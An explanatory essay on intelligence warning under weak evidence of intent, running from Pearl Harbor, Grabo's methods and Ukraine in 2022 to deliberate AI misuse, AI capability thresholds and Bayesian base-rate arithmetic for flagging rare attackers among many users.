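# Warning of Deliberate AI-Enabled Attacks When Evidence of Intent Is Weak

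## What is attack warning, and when is a sign of intent "soft"?

Attack warning means noticing that someone is preparing to do harm and telling a person who can still do something about it. Armies have always tried to do this, but it became a specialty with its own staff in the first years of the Cold War, when American officials who remembered Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor no longer expected wars to begin with a declaration. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 led analysts to start listing what an enemy would probably do before attacking. Within weeks of North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, an interagency Watch Committee was meeting regularly in Washington to review the evidence.

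Attack warning now also covers people or states that might use AI models to carry out an attack, and states that might secretly race for a decisive lead in AI. In both cases, an outside observer will usually see activity that has an ordinary explanation. Research on past surprises is useful mainly because it deals with this kind of evidence.

### From a sign to a decision

Cynthia Grabo, who worked for the Watch Committee through all of its 25 years, describes the method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). The work starts with a list of indicators. Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that an adversary should or may take before hostilities, such as calling up reservists, and "indication" for a report that the step is happening. Most people use "indicator" for both, meaning an observable event or condition that makes a particular hostile act more or less likely. Collectors look for the items on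 the list by intercepting messages, photographing bases, running agents or reading newspapers. Analysts then judge what the findings mean together, and someone takes that judgment to a decision-maker, who may or may not act.

Grabo thinks judgment matters most in warning. Collectors cannot supply a finished warning, because a warning is a hypothesis that nobody can confirm until it is too late. She compares the evidence to testimony in court, where a jury may acquit despite plentiful testimony because it is circumstantial, the defendant has a good reputation, or nobody can see a motive. She also thinks the newest information gets too much attention. A puzzling report from months ago may explain today's. The last ten days before an attack sometimes bring fewer signs than the preceding weeks, so an analyst who follows only the daily reports can conclude that the danger is passing just as the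 preparations are complete.

A correct judgment still has to reach the decision-maker. Grabo insists in *Warning Intelligence* that he must know he has been warned and must trust the people warning him enough to act. Even then, the economist Thomas Schelling observed, people hold back "until they are sure it is the occasion", and by that time the chance to act has generally gone. Schelling wrote this in his foreword to the best-known book on Pearl Harbor, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes it. The analyst faces a similar choice between sounding the alarm now and waiting to learn more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyzes that choice mathematically.

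Warnings also differ in how much they specify. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of attack is becoming likely, without its time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice of a specific attack, with enough detail to stop or blunt it. Professionals define the two differently, and Grabo separates them by time. For her, strategic warning comes while leaders can still choose a response, and tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving or can no longer be recalled. On either definition, a government can have one without the other. By late 1941 Washington expected war with Japan and had spent decades planning for it, but it did not expect aircraft over Hawaii on a Sunday morning. That is why an article in Small Wars Journal, following the CIA's definition, counts Pearl Harbor as a tactical surprise despite its consequences.

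A warning system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that was not going to happen, and a miss is an attack for which nobody gave usable warning in time. Both are hard to count. If a government reacts to a warning and the adversary then calls off the attack, the warning looks the same as a false alarm, and Grabo concedes that one can rarely prove it wasn't.

A warning failure can be partial. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence judged that Syria was not heading for war, yet its reports of the Syrian build-up led the army to raise its force on the Golan Heights from 77 tanks to 177. The scholar Azar Gat, in a reply to a critic that appears in *Strategic Surprise*, a 2025 article from the Israeli security institute INSS, says the Heights would have fallen without those tanks and a last-minute mobilization after an agent's warning. Gat also counts about a dozen attempts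 in the twentieth century to open a war with a surprise attack, and finds that all of them succeeded. But this count could easily miss attacks that planners abandoned because the intended victim had become alert.

### Pearl Harbor: buried signals or missing ones

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, killing more than 2,400 people and bringing the United States into the Second World War. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher for over a year. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, in January the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, had passed on a report from Peru's envoy that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor in the event of trouble. A short history from the Hoover Institution describes a March report that raised the possibility of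 a surprise attack on Oahu, the island where the base lies. It also recounts that Washington learned on December 3 that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes, and that the FBI in Honolulu watched consulate staff burn papers on December 6.

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history *Pearl Harbor*, for which Schelling wrote the foreword, explains how an attack with so many forerunners could come as a surprise. She borrows two terms from radio engineering. Signals are evidence that points to the coming attack, and noise is all other evidence, including evidence that points elsewhere. In 1941 the signals were scattered across several agencies, where bureaucracy delayed some and secrecy kept others from being shared. They were also mixed with many more signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Americans failed to foresee the attack, she wrote, "because of a plethora of irrelevant"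 materials, not for lack of relevant ones. The noise is easy to overlook in hindsight. In passages quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), she points out that signals which later seemed unmistakable were ambiguous at the time, and that there was good evidence for all the wrong interpretations.

The main rival account holds that nobody collected the decisive signals. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, wrote in a 1991 article on HistoryNet, "There were no true signals". Japan told none of its diplomats about the plan, so reading their mail could not reveal it. The strike force kept radio silence, and American codebreakers could make out only 10 to 15 percent of each message in the main naval code. Kahn also gives little weight to one of the often-cited clues, Tokyo's requests for reports on ships in Pearl Harbor, because the Americans intercepted 20 such messages about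 Hawaii between August and early December, and 59 about the Philippines.

Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, reaches a similar view by comparing a wider range of failures and successes. He finds that precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it separate the successes from the failures more than imagination or better analysis do.

*Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker 2013), a history for the National Security Agency, reports instead that the Navy had intercepted many of the relevant naval messages but left them untranslated until 1945. The messages revealed a massive carrier force with an objective far from both Indochina and the Philippines. Parker argues that the Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had put its codebreakers on naval rather than diplomatic traffic. Kahn knew of this research and called it hindsight too, since none of the messages referred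 specifically to an attack on Pearl Harbor.

Kahn is right about what American officials could read, but a message naming the target is a very demanding standard, and few warnings would meet it. Wohlstetter never claimed that the individual signals were clear. The disagreement is over whether the remedy is better analysis or better collection, and here the two are harder to separate than either side allows. Grabo thinks the Navy could have averted the disaster by using all its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese force, and she cites this as an example of poor collection resulting from a poor assessment of the threat. Some signals were missing because of an earlier judgment about where to expect trouble.

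### Known threats and unimagined ones

In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025), Shmuel Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, separates surprises by what the victim had thought of beforehand. A "situational" surprise, such as Pearl Harbor or the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, comes from a known threat that the victim considered improbable in the circumstances or at that time. A "fundamental" surprise comes from a threat that the victim had never considered possible. Bar's example is the atomic bomb in 1945. Japan's leaders knew of the technology behind it, but thought it infeasible and did not expect the Americans to build one.

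The border between them is not sharp. Bar suggests that September 11 was a fundamental surprise because American intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners as weapons. But the Hoover history cites information from 1998 about terrorist plans to fly a plane loaded with explosives into the World Trade Center. Whether a government has "considered" a threat depends on how narrowly one describes it and whether one report in one office counts.

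The distinction between situational and fundamental surprise still matters in practice, because a list of indicators covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Careful reading of the evidence can prevent a situational surprise, but preventing a fundamental one requires changing the list. Bar wants agencies to pick improbable but very damaging scenarios in advance and write down what the first signs of each would be. In his foreword, Schelling calls the underlying weakness "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

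### What makes an indicator soft

Suppose an intelligence service obtains a copy of an enemy's attack order that gives the target and date. The order might have been planted, or nobody might intend to carry it out, but there are few other explanations besides a real attack. Now suppose the service learns instead that a man has bought a large amount of fertilizer, a general has made a warlike speech, or someone has asked a chatbot how a water plant's control systems work. The man may be a farmer, and the general may want a bigger budget. The chatbot user may be an engineering student, a novelist, an employee of the plant or someone who wants to poison a town.

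The purchase, the speech and the question are soft indicators, which are signs of intent that also fit innocent explanations. They change the probability that an actor intends to attack but do not establish whether it does. Grabo wanted analysts to weigh both intent, which here means what an actor has decided or is disposed to do, and capability, which is what it is able to do.

Hard evidence of intent is sometimes available. In the spring of 1942, the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii, who could by then read a small part of Japan's naval traffic, saw signs of a large operation against a place with the map code "AF". According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), they reconstructed the Japanese map grid and concluded that AF was Midway Island. To check, the Americans had Midway announce by unencrypted radio that its fresh-water plant had failed. A Japanese message soon reported that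 AF was short of water. In the battle that followed, American planes sank four Japanese carriers. The test worked because almost nothing could explain the Japanese message except AF being Midway, but most signs of intent can't be tested this way.

A sign of intent is soft when its meaning is unclear, which is a separate question from whether the report of it is true. Grabo uses "it may indicate" for a confirmed event with an unclear meaning and "if true, this indicates" for a report that may be false. Both kinds of doubt arose before Pearl Harbor. Grew's report named the target, but it was hearsay from a foreign diplomat, and the United States had no adequate sources in Japan to check it. The burning of papers in Honolulu was beyond doubt. It was fairly hard evidence of a break with the United States, but it was soft evidence of an attack on Hawaii because it hardly pointed there at all.

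A sign of intent is even softer if it has appeared before without an attack following. In late 1941, several of Japan's carriers dropped out of the radio traffic that American listeners were following. The same thing had happened in February and July, when the listeners correctly guessed that the carriers were staying near Japan. They guessed the same this time, but the carriers were crossing the North Pacific to attack Pearl Harbor.

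### Misuse and crash programs

Deliberate AI misuse means that a person, group or state uses an AI model to plan or carry out an attack. Much of the early evidence will look like the question about the water plant. A crash program is a concentrated, usually secret, state effort to reach a decisive technical capability quickly. In AI, it would require chips, electricity and skilled researchers, all of which ordinary companies also use on a large scale.

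A crash program belongs beside attacks because it poses a similar problem of evidence. Someone hides a purpose behind activity with legitimate uses, and rivals who find out late have fewer options. Unlike an attack, a crash program has no target or scheduled strike, it need not harm anyone on the day it succeeds, and the government running it may sincerely regard it as defense. Researchers who study strategic surprise already include events other than attacks. Avner Barnea, whose criticism Gat was answering in the INSS article, counts the building of the Berlin Wall and Egypt's 1977 peace initiative as strategic surprises.

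The closest precedent is nuclear. In a 1979 essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter applied the idea of noise to weapons programs, treating civilian nuclear power as the noise. India's CIRUS reactor and its plutonium separation plant were part of an ambitious electricity plan, in which the plutonium would fuel advanced reactors decades later. They judge that plans of this kind began as sincere, if badly conceived, economics. Even so, the plans left India needing very little extra effort to make an explosive. An inspector searching the early program for a hidden purpose might have found none, because India had not yet decided to make one. Because intent can form after the capability is in place, they measure usable warning time from the moment when observers can reliably tell military work from civilian work. If a bomb is only days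 away by then, inspection has provided almost no usable warning.

Attack warning does not cover accidents, in which an AI system fails and causes harm that nobody wanted. Accidents involve no plan to uncover and no adversary hiding one, and engineers can learn from fault records and testing. Attack warning also does not cover AI systems that act harmfully without human instruction. In those cases no person has given an order, bought materials or recruited accomplices, so the traces that warning analysts look for may not exist, and the evidence has to come from the system's own behavior. A person who decides to cause harm and orders an AI agent to do it commits deliberate misuse, even if the order is vague and leaves every detail to the agent.

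## Should warning rest on what an adversary can do or on what it means to do?

Under an old military rule, commanders estimate what the enemy can do instead of guessing what he plans to do, so they don't have to resolve ambiguous evidence of intent. The rule grew out of the needs of field commanders, and Grabo thinks they should follow it. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces in Korea advanced toward the Chinese border while China massed troops on the other side. Their commanders presumed China did not intend to enter the war, so they prepared no defense against the Chinese army, even though it was able to attack. The Chinese offensive in late November came close to destroying the American-led forces.

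Capability has practical advantages as evidence. An army is hard to hide because it lives in known bases, trains outdoors and moves in large numbers. Estimates of enemy strength also stay useful for longer than estimates of enemy plans, because a leader can change his mind overnight but can't raise and equip an armored division that fast. And a real build-up is hard to fake because it is expensive, which makes it what political scientists call a costly signal. A government with peaceful aims can make a warlike speech for nothing, but it would have to spend heavily to put 100,000 soldiers on a border, so the deployment is stronger evidence than the speech.

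Most capability goes unused. France could do Belgium terrible harm, but Belgian officials don't worry that it will. A warning service that reported every such capability would never stop warning. Governments also want to know whether an attack is coming. Grabo notes that inquiries into intelligence failures rarely criticize estimates of enemy strength and instead focus on why nobody said the attack was coming.

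In her account, analysts judge intentions all the time, mostly without writing it down. They may go years without reporting that China is unlikely to attack the offshore islands in the Taiwan Strait, because nothing suggests that it will, but their silence is a judgment of intent. Some analysts say intentions are unknowable only when the situation changes and they can no longer confidently judge an attack unlikely.

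### A build-up as evidence of intent

Grabo argues that an adversary's capabilities can be as hard to judge as its intentions. Analysts usually underestimate the forces in a build-up. China's deployments to Manchuria before its 1950 offensive were probably at least double most estimates at the time. Analysts can also overestimate, as the United States did with Soviet missile strength in the 1950s. Supplies are even harder to count, and an army of any size can do very little without fuel and ammunition. Intentions are sometimes easier to judge. During the Vietnam War, American analysts could often tell several days ahead that a Communist offensive was coming, but were unsure whether the units involved could carry it out.

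Her main argument is that the two cannot be separated. States do not ordinarily pay for a large and sudden build-up unless they expect to use it, so the build-up is itself evidence of intent, and often the best single piece. She asks skeptics to imagine the German high command in the spring of 1944, looking across the Channel at the Allied forces in Britain and concluding that nobody could tell what they were for. The Germans knew that an invasion was coming. (They were wrong about the beaches, partly because the Allies had invented an army opposite Calais, so even this build-up gave them strategic rather than tactical warning.)

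The argument depends on a departure from normal behavior as well as on size. A large army in its usual barracks indicates little, but calling up reserves and moving fuel and ammunition forward is expensive and unusual.

Grabo offers this as an inference about probability, and it is a poor guide to timing. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20 and 21, 1968, had deployed to the border in early May and waited more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations in a few days. Partly because of cases like these, American analysts stopped sorting their indicators into long-range and short-range.

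A harder problem is that a state may build up its forces to frighten someone into concessions. Grabo replies that a government that will attack unless it gets its way does intend to attack, even if it never has to. She cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles because it thought an American attack was likely. Her argument covers conditional threats but not pure bluffs, in which the government would back down if refused. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, many people favored bluffing as the explanation for its buildup.

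### Multiplying capability by intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the two ideas into a formula. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, a blog post from Imperial College London, traces the defense analysts' adage "threat = capability x intent" to his version:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because capability and intent are multiplied, the threat is zero if either is zero, however large the other is. If they were added, a heavily armed friend would look about as threatening as a poorly armed enemy. A threat can therefore be removed by eliminating either capability or intent. Singer was interested in reducing capability, and proposed that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

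The formula has no natural units, but it can be read as a probability. Let intent be the chance that an actor attempts an attack in a given year, and capability the chance that an attempt succeeds. Their product is the chance of a successful attack that year. Suppose an actor would succeed 90% of the time but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying. The threat is 0.09% a year. Perfecting the capability raises it only to 0.1%, whereas raising the chance of an attempt to 1 in 10 raises it to 9%. When capability is already high and intent is close to zero, nearly all the uncertainty about the threat comes from the estimate of intent. An analyst who cannot tell whether the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 is unsure of the threat by a factor of ten, even with a precise estimate of capability.

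Because capability and intent are both estimates, mistakenly setting either to zero is dangerous. In Korea, commanders were so confident China would stay out that they dismissed its very large capability. The formula also treats capability and intent as separate quantities, but Grabo argues that they are not. A build-up increases capability and should also raise the estimate of intent, so an analyst who adjusts only capability will underestimate the change in threat. Over longer periods, capability can come before intent, as it did in India's nuclear program, so a low estimate of intent today is weak reassurance about a capability that will last for decades.

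### What agencies and leaders have relied on

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments use in practice. For her 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She examined British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She looked at which indicators people cited to explain their views of the adversary's long-term aims, and whether those views changed when the indicators did.

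The intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions by its military strength. American estimates in the late 1970s predicted that Soviet foreign policy would become more aggressive as the military balance shifted in Moscow's favor. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were weaker also thought Soviet aims were more moderate. Britain's Chiefs of Staff reasoned in much the same way about Germany. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after the war began.

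Political leaders paid much less attention to these counts. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave him a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention Soviet military capabilities. Leaders relied more on vivid events and on their impressions of people they had met. Carter came to see the Soviet Union as expansionist after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, six months after a summit at which he thought he and Leonid Brezhnev had come to understand each other. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, considered the invasion an aberration and still saw the Soviets as opportunists. In the 1930s, Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers used Hitler's private assurances as evidence of what he would do next.

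Yarhi-Milo thinks the agencies favored military indicators because they were good at counting weapons. This could make their reasoning circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities and then inferred intentions from those estimates. The agencies also had trouble competing with policymakers' firsthand impressions of Soviet leaders. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled having to concede that Carter, who had met Brezhnev, might understand him better than Turner did.

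Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that a warning based on capability may fail to persuade a leader who has formed his own view of the adversary's intentions. They do not settle which kind of evidence is better, because she does not try to establish who was right and she studied long-term aims rather than imminent attacks. The British evidence is also less conclusive, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, not the Chiefs of Staff's.

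### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, several governments watched the same build-up and disagreed about what it meant. The build-up began in the spring of 2021, when Russia moved as many as 80,000 troops to the border, by Ukrainian estimates. Most of them later returned to their bases, but The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence found some troops and equipment still near the border, which would make a later mobilization quicker. By early November, about 90,000 troops were near the border, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

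*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes other signs that observers could see. Prominent units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed there afterward, along with large stocks of ammunition. Journalists and the public could follow the build-up through social media posts and a private company's satellite pictures. Medical supplies then arrived, including blood, which an army on exercise would hardly need in quantity. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that there were more than 150,000 troops and said they would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, once the political decision was made.

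Russia's deployment in the spring of 2021 is a difficult case for Grabo's argument. The American secretary of state called it the largest concentration of Russian forces on Ukraine's borders since 2014, but Russia did not invade for another ten months. Anyone who had treated the deployment as proof of an imminent attack would have raised a false alarm, even though it turned out to be useful preparation for the invasion.

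American and British officials had evidence of Russia's intent as well as troop counts. According to US officials, American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and learned its plans in "extraordinary detail". By October 2021 this intelligence pointed to a major attack. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, also supplied material on Russian intent. Even so, the Americans were still saying in January that Vladimir Putin had not yet decided, and President Biden did not say he was convinced that Putin had decided until the week before the invasion. Officials had suggested January 20 and February 16 as possible invasion dates, and both were wrong.

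French military intelligence had understood the build-up clearly, its new director later said. But it reasoned that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror-imaging, or attributing one's own reasoning to the adversary. Intelligence from allies changed French minds on the evening before the attack. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to, and that thousands of scenarios remained open. He was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

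Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his inner circle thought that an invasion would be irrational and that Putin was bluffing. Ukraine's military expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had gone on since 2014, and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Zelensky also had reasons to play down the danger in public. Talk of invasion was hurting the economy, and he feared panic would make people flee.

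Access to Russian plans explains part of this disagreement, but probably not all of it, because Zelensky had the British and American assessments and still did not believe them. The French and the Ukrainians were asking whether an invasion would make sense, while the Americans and the British gave more weight to their evidence of what Russian leaders were preparing to do.

The French judged Russia's capability better than the Americans, who had expected Kyiv to fall easily. A senior Ukrainian official recalls being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes leading experts' judgments of Russian and Ukrainian military capacity as "wildly at variance with reality". Analysts could count tanks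 but had no good way to measure training, morale or the will to fight.

This mistake did not make the American warning wrong, because Putin had made it too. He expected little resistance, and his forces had supplies for about four days. A forecast of an attack should rest on what the attacker believes it can do. The French estimated the toll of an invasion more accurately, but they assumed that Putin shared their view and so wrongly concluded that he would not invade.

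### Should analysts believe what leaders say?

The American assessment became firm only after specific intelligence on Moscow's plans arrived. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, argue that Putin had shown his aims long before, and largely in public. They cite a reported 2003 threat to the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yanukovych that Russia would occupy Crimea and much of southeastern Ukraine if he signed an association agreement with the European Union. They also cite Putin's 2007 speech in Munich and his 2021 essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians. The essay alarmed analysts and policymakers but did not convince them that an invasion was imminent. Russia's 2015 intervention in Syria also surprised Washington, although Russian officials had signaled beforehand how much the survival of Syria's government mattered to them.

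Bick and Potter accept that it was often reasonable to discount such talk in the past. They think this has changed because institutions now constrain leaders less and more countries have personal rule. A public statement then works more like a commitment to the public and to the elites whose support the leader needs. That would make talk more costly than the theory of costly signals assumes.

They also concede that statements reveal broad aims but are much less reliable about timing or method. Putin assured President Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and only days before invading Ukraine he told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull troops back.

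The argument is plausible for long-term aims, but Bick and Potter support it only with threats that came true. They do not count the leaders who made similar threats and then did nothing, so it is hard to say how much a threat should raise the estimated odds of an attack. Still, it is clearly a mistake to ignore threats because they are easy to make and then trust reassurances, which are just as easy to make. An attacker has an obvious reason to promise peace falsely, so such a promise deserves less weight than a grievance its leader has repeated in public for 15 years.

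### Warnings about what AI can do

AI developers have mostly focused on what an adversary could do. Many publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model would be dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds in the 2024 and 2025 versions. A model reached OpenAI's "high" level if it could automate cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Amazon asked whether a model would help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities, beyond what publicly available tools already allowed. One test set by Magic, a smaller developer, was a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for finding previously unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

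Meta started with a harmful outcome, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, described how an attack could cause it, and then listed the capabilities the attack would require. But even here the attacker is hypothetical, and none of these thresholds depends on evidence that a real person or government is planning an attack.

This is reasonable for the decision at hand, because a company can test a model before releasing it, when there are no users whose intentions it could judge. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless consider capability an incomplete measure of risk, because the same capability may be manageable or intolerable depending on the safeguards and the attackers. They also criticize undefined terms such as "meaningful" and "significant", which leave room for argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

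Governments have issued warnings of the same kind. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on June 22, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that frontier AI models would transform both attack and defense within months rather than years. New Zealand's NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) bases the warning on the speed and scale at which these models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The news site CyberScoop read the statement as a forecast that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available within the year, though the statement sets no such date. CyberScoop also noted that the agencies cited no secret sources.

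The agencies said that adversaries were already using AI, but they named no attacker, plan or target. They told organizations to install security updates faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, and rehearse their response to a break-in. Each of these measures helps no matter who attacks, so organizations can take them without judging intent. This is the field commander's rule applied to computer networks, where it works well, but it doesn't help an investigator decide which of a million users to look at.

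### When everyone has the capability

Once a dangerous capability is widely available, having it will probably no longer distinguish attackers from anyone else. Suppose that in a country of ten million adults, 1,000 have the skill to disable a water plant and 100 would like to. If skill and malice are unrelated, there is only about one chance in a hundred that anybody has both, and the police could limit their search to the 1,000. If an AI model then gives everyone the skill, all 100 people who would like to disable the plant are able to, and the police have to search among ten million. In Singer's terms, capability is now close to its maximum for everybody, and only intent varies.

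Jackson and colleagues conclude that a sophisticated cyberattack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. They recount Anthropic's report of a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of entry points to private networks, collected passwords, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Investigators can therefore rely less on skill to narrow their list of suspects.

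The spread of a capability can also make thresholds less useful. If a company assesses only what its new model adds to tools that anyone can already get, it may find little added danger even when the total danger is high. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with earlier ones can gradually normalize risks that people would once have found intolerable.

The claim holds for possessing a tool but not for using it. The extortionist of 2025 had a kind of tool that ordinary programmers also use, but few programmers scan thousands of strangers' networks and collect the passwords. The claim also assumes that the model supplies everything an attack needs. Someone who wants to poison a reservoir still has to get the poison and reach the water. Steps like these become more informative as knowledge becomes less so. As long as the most capable models are hard to get, a determined effort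 to get around the controls is also some evidence about the person making it, although curious people and security researchers try it too.

The kinds of evidence compare roughly as follows, with the AI examples alongside the military ones.

| Indicator | Visibility | Lead time | Cost to fake | Power to separate attackers from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a large standing army | High | Years | High | Low, since most armies stay at home |
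| Capability: access to a widely available AI model | High to the company running it, otherwise low | Little or none | Very low | Almost none |
| Preparation: a sudden troop build-up | High | Days to months | High | Fairly high, but it also fits exercises and bluffs |
| Preparation: blood and ammunition near the front | Moderate | Days to weeks | Moderate | High |
| Preparation: using AI to probe one victim's network | Moderate, to the AI company and the victim | Minutes to weeks | Low | Moderate, since hired security testers do it too |
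| Intent: a leader's repeated public aims | High | Years | Low | Low to moderate, and poor on timing |
| Intent: secret plans or orders | Very low | Days to months | Moderate, since an enemy can plant them | High |

Grabo could infer intent from capability because a military build-up is expensive and unusual. Using a chatbot is neither, so the same inference fails for most AI misuse until the user does something ordinary users don't. A state's crash AI program would still be expensive, but it may not look unusual compared with what private companies are building.

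## How much can one ambiguous sign reveal?

How far a soft indicator shifts the odds of an attack is a matter of arithmetic, and the rule for it goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who helped test the rule on warning problems, uses its most convenient form in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972):

Revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

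The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the sign appeared. For an analyst watching a large population, they come from the base rate, which is how common attackers are in that population. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is if someone is preparing an attack than if nobody is. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border, and an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it isn't, so the ratio is 2. If the odds of war were 1 to 9 (10%) before the report, they are now 2 to 9 (about 18%).

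The formula does not include how alarming a sign looks. If a general makes a warlike speech every week, whether or not tensions are high, one more speech has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the odds.

People often forget the prior odds. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives an example set in the Vietnam War. An American pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked his mission. In tests he identified such planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. The prior odds that the plane was Cambodian are therefore 15 to 85. The pilot's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%), which raises the odds to 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. The plane was probably Vietnamese, but someone who forgot the prior odds would put the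 probability that it was Cambodian at 80%.

### A hundred attackers among a billion users

The base rate matters far more when attackers are rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI company has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its detector flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about a million innocent people, so roughly one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

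This detector is extremely good, with a likelihood ratio of 990 that few soft indicators come near. But the prior odds are 1 to 10 million, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10,000. Catching every attacker would add only one more correct flag, while cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% would make each flag about ten times as informative.

Teachers who use software to detect AI-written essays have a milder version of the problem. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detector catches 95 of the 100 AI-written essays but also flags roughly 500 that students wrote themselves, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written.

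A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose reviewers look at every flagged user and keep 90% of the attackers but only 1% of the others. About 89 attackers and 10,000 innocent people remain, so about one flag in 113 is now correct. However, the two stages together miss 11 of the 100 attackers.

It is hard to make a second check independent of the first, though. If the detector flags a novelist because her questions about poison look like a murderer's, a reviewer who reads the same questions may well make the same mistake. If reviewers cleared only half of the innocent people instead of 99%, only about one in 5,600 of the remaining flags would be right. A useful second check needs different information, such as whether the person has bought anything.

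### How likely must an attack be before someone raises the alarm?

Even a flag that is almost certainly wrong can justify a response if the response is cheap enough. The rule is to alert when

probability of attack > C / (C + L)

where C is the cost of a false alarm and L is the loss that a timely alert would avert. If the probability of attack is p, raising the alarm wastes C with probability 1 − p, while staying quiet forfeits L with probability p. The alarm is the better choice once pL exceeds (1 − p)C, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula. If a timely alert would avert a loss 99 times as large as the cost of a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

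In the example of the billion users, a flag from the first round justifies only a response whose burden is less than about a ten-thousandth of the harm from an attack. Reading the flagged conversation might qualify. At five minutes each, a million conversations would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. That could be worthwhile to find 99 people who are planning mass murder, but sending the police to a million innocent people's homes would not be.

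Engineers who design detectors use the same rule. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026) states it as a minimum likelihood ratio, equal to the prior odds against the event multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If the two errors are equally harmful, a company facing odds of 10 million to 1 against would need a ratio above 10 million before acting. If a miss is 100,000 times as harmful, a ratio of 100 is enough.

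L includes only what a *timely* alert would avert. If an alert would come too late to avert anything, L is zero and the threshold rises to 100%.

### Three signs, or one sign three times

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival state is running a secret AI program, which is odds of 1 to 19. Three signs then appear, each three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 three times and gets 27 to 19, or about 59%.

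Now suppose all three signs are reports that trace back to one defector. They count as only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 3 to 19 and the probability is about 14%. If the alert threshold were 25%, the same three reports would lead the analyst to raise the alarm in the first case but not in the second.

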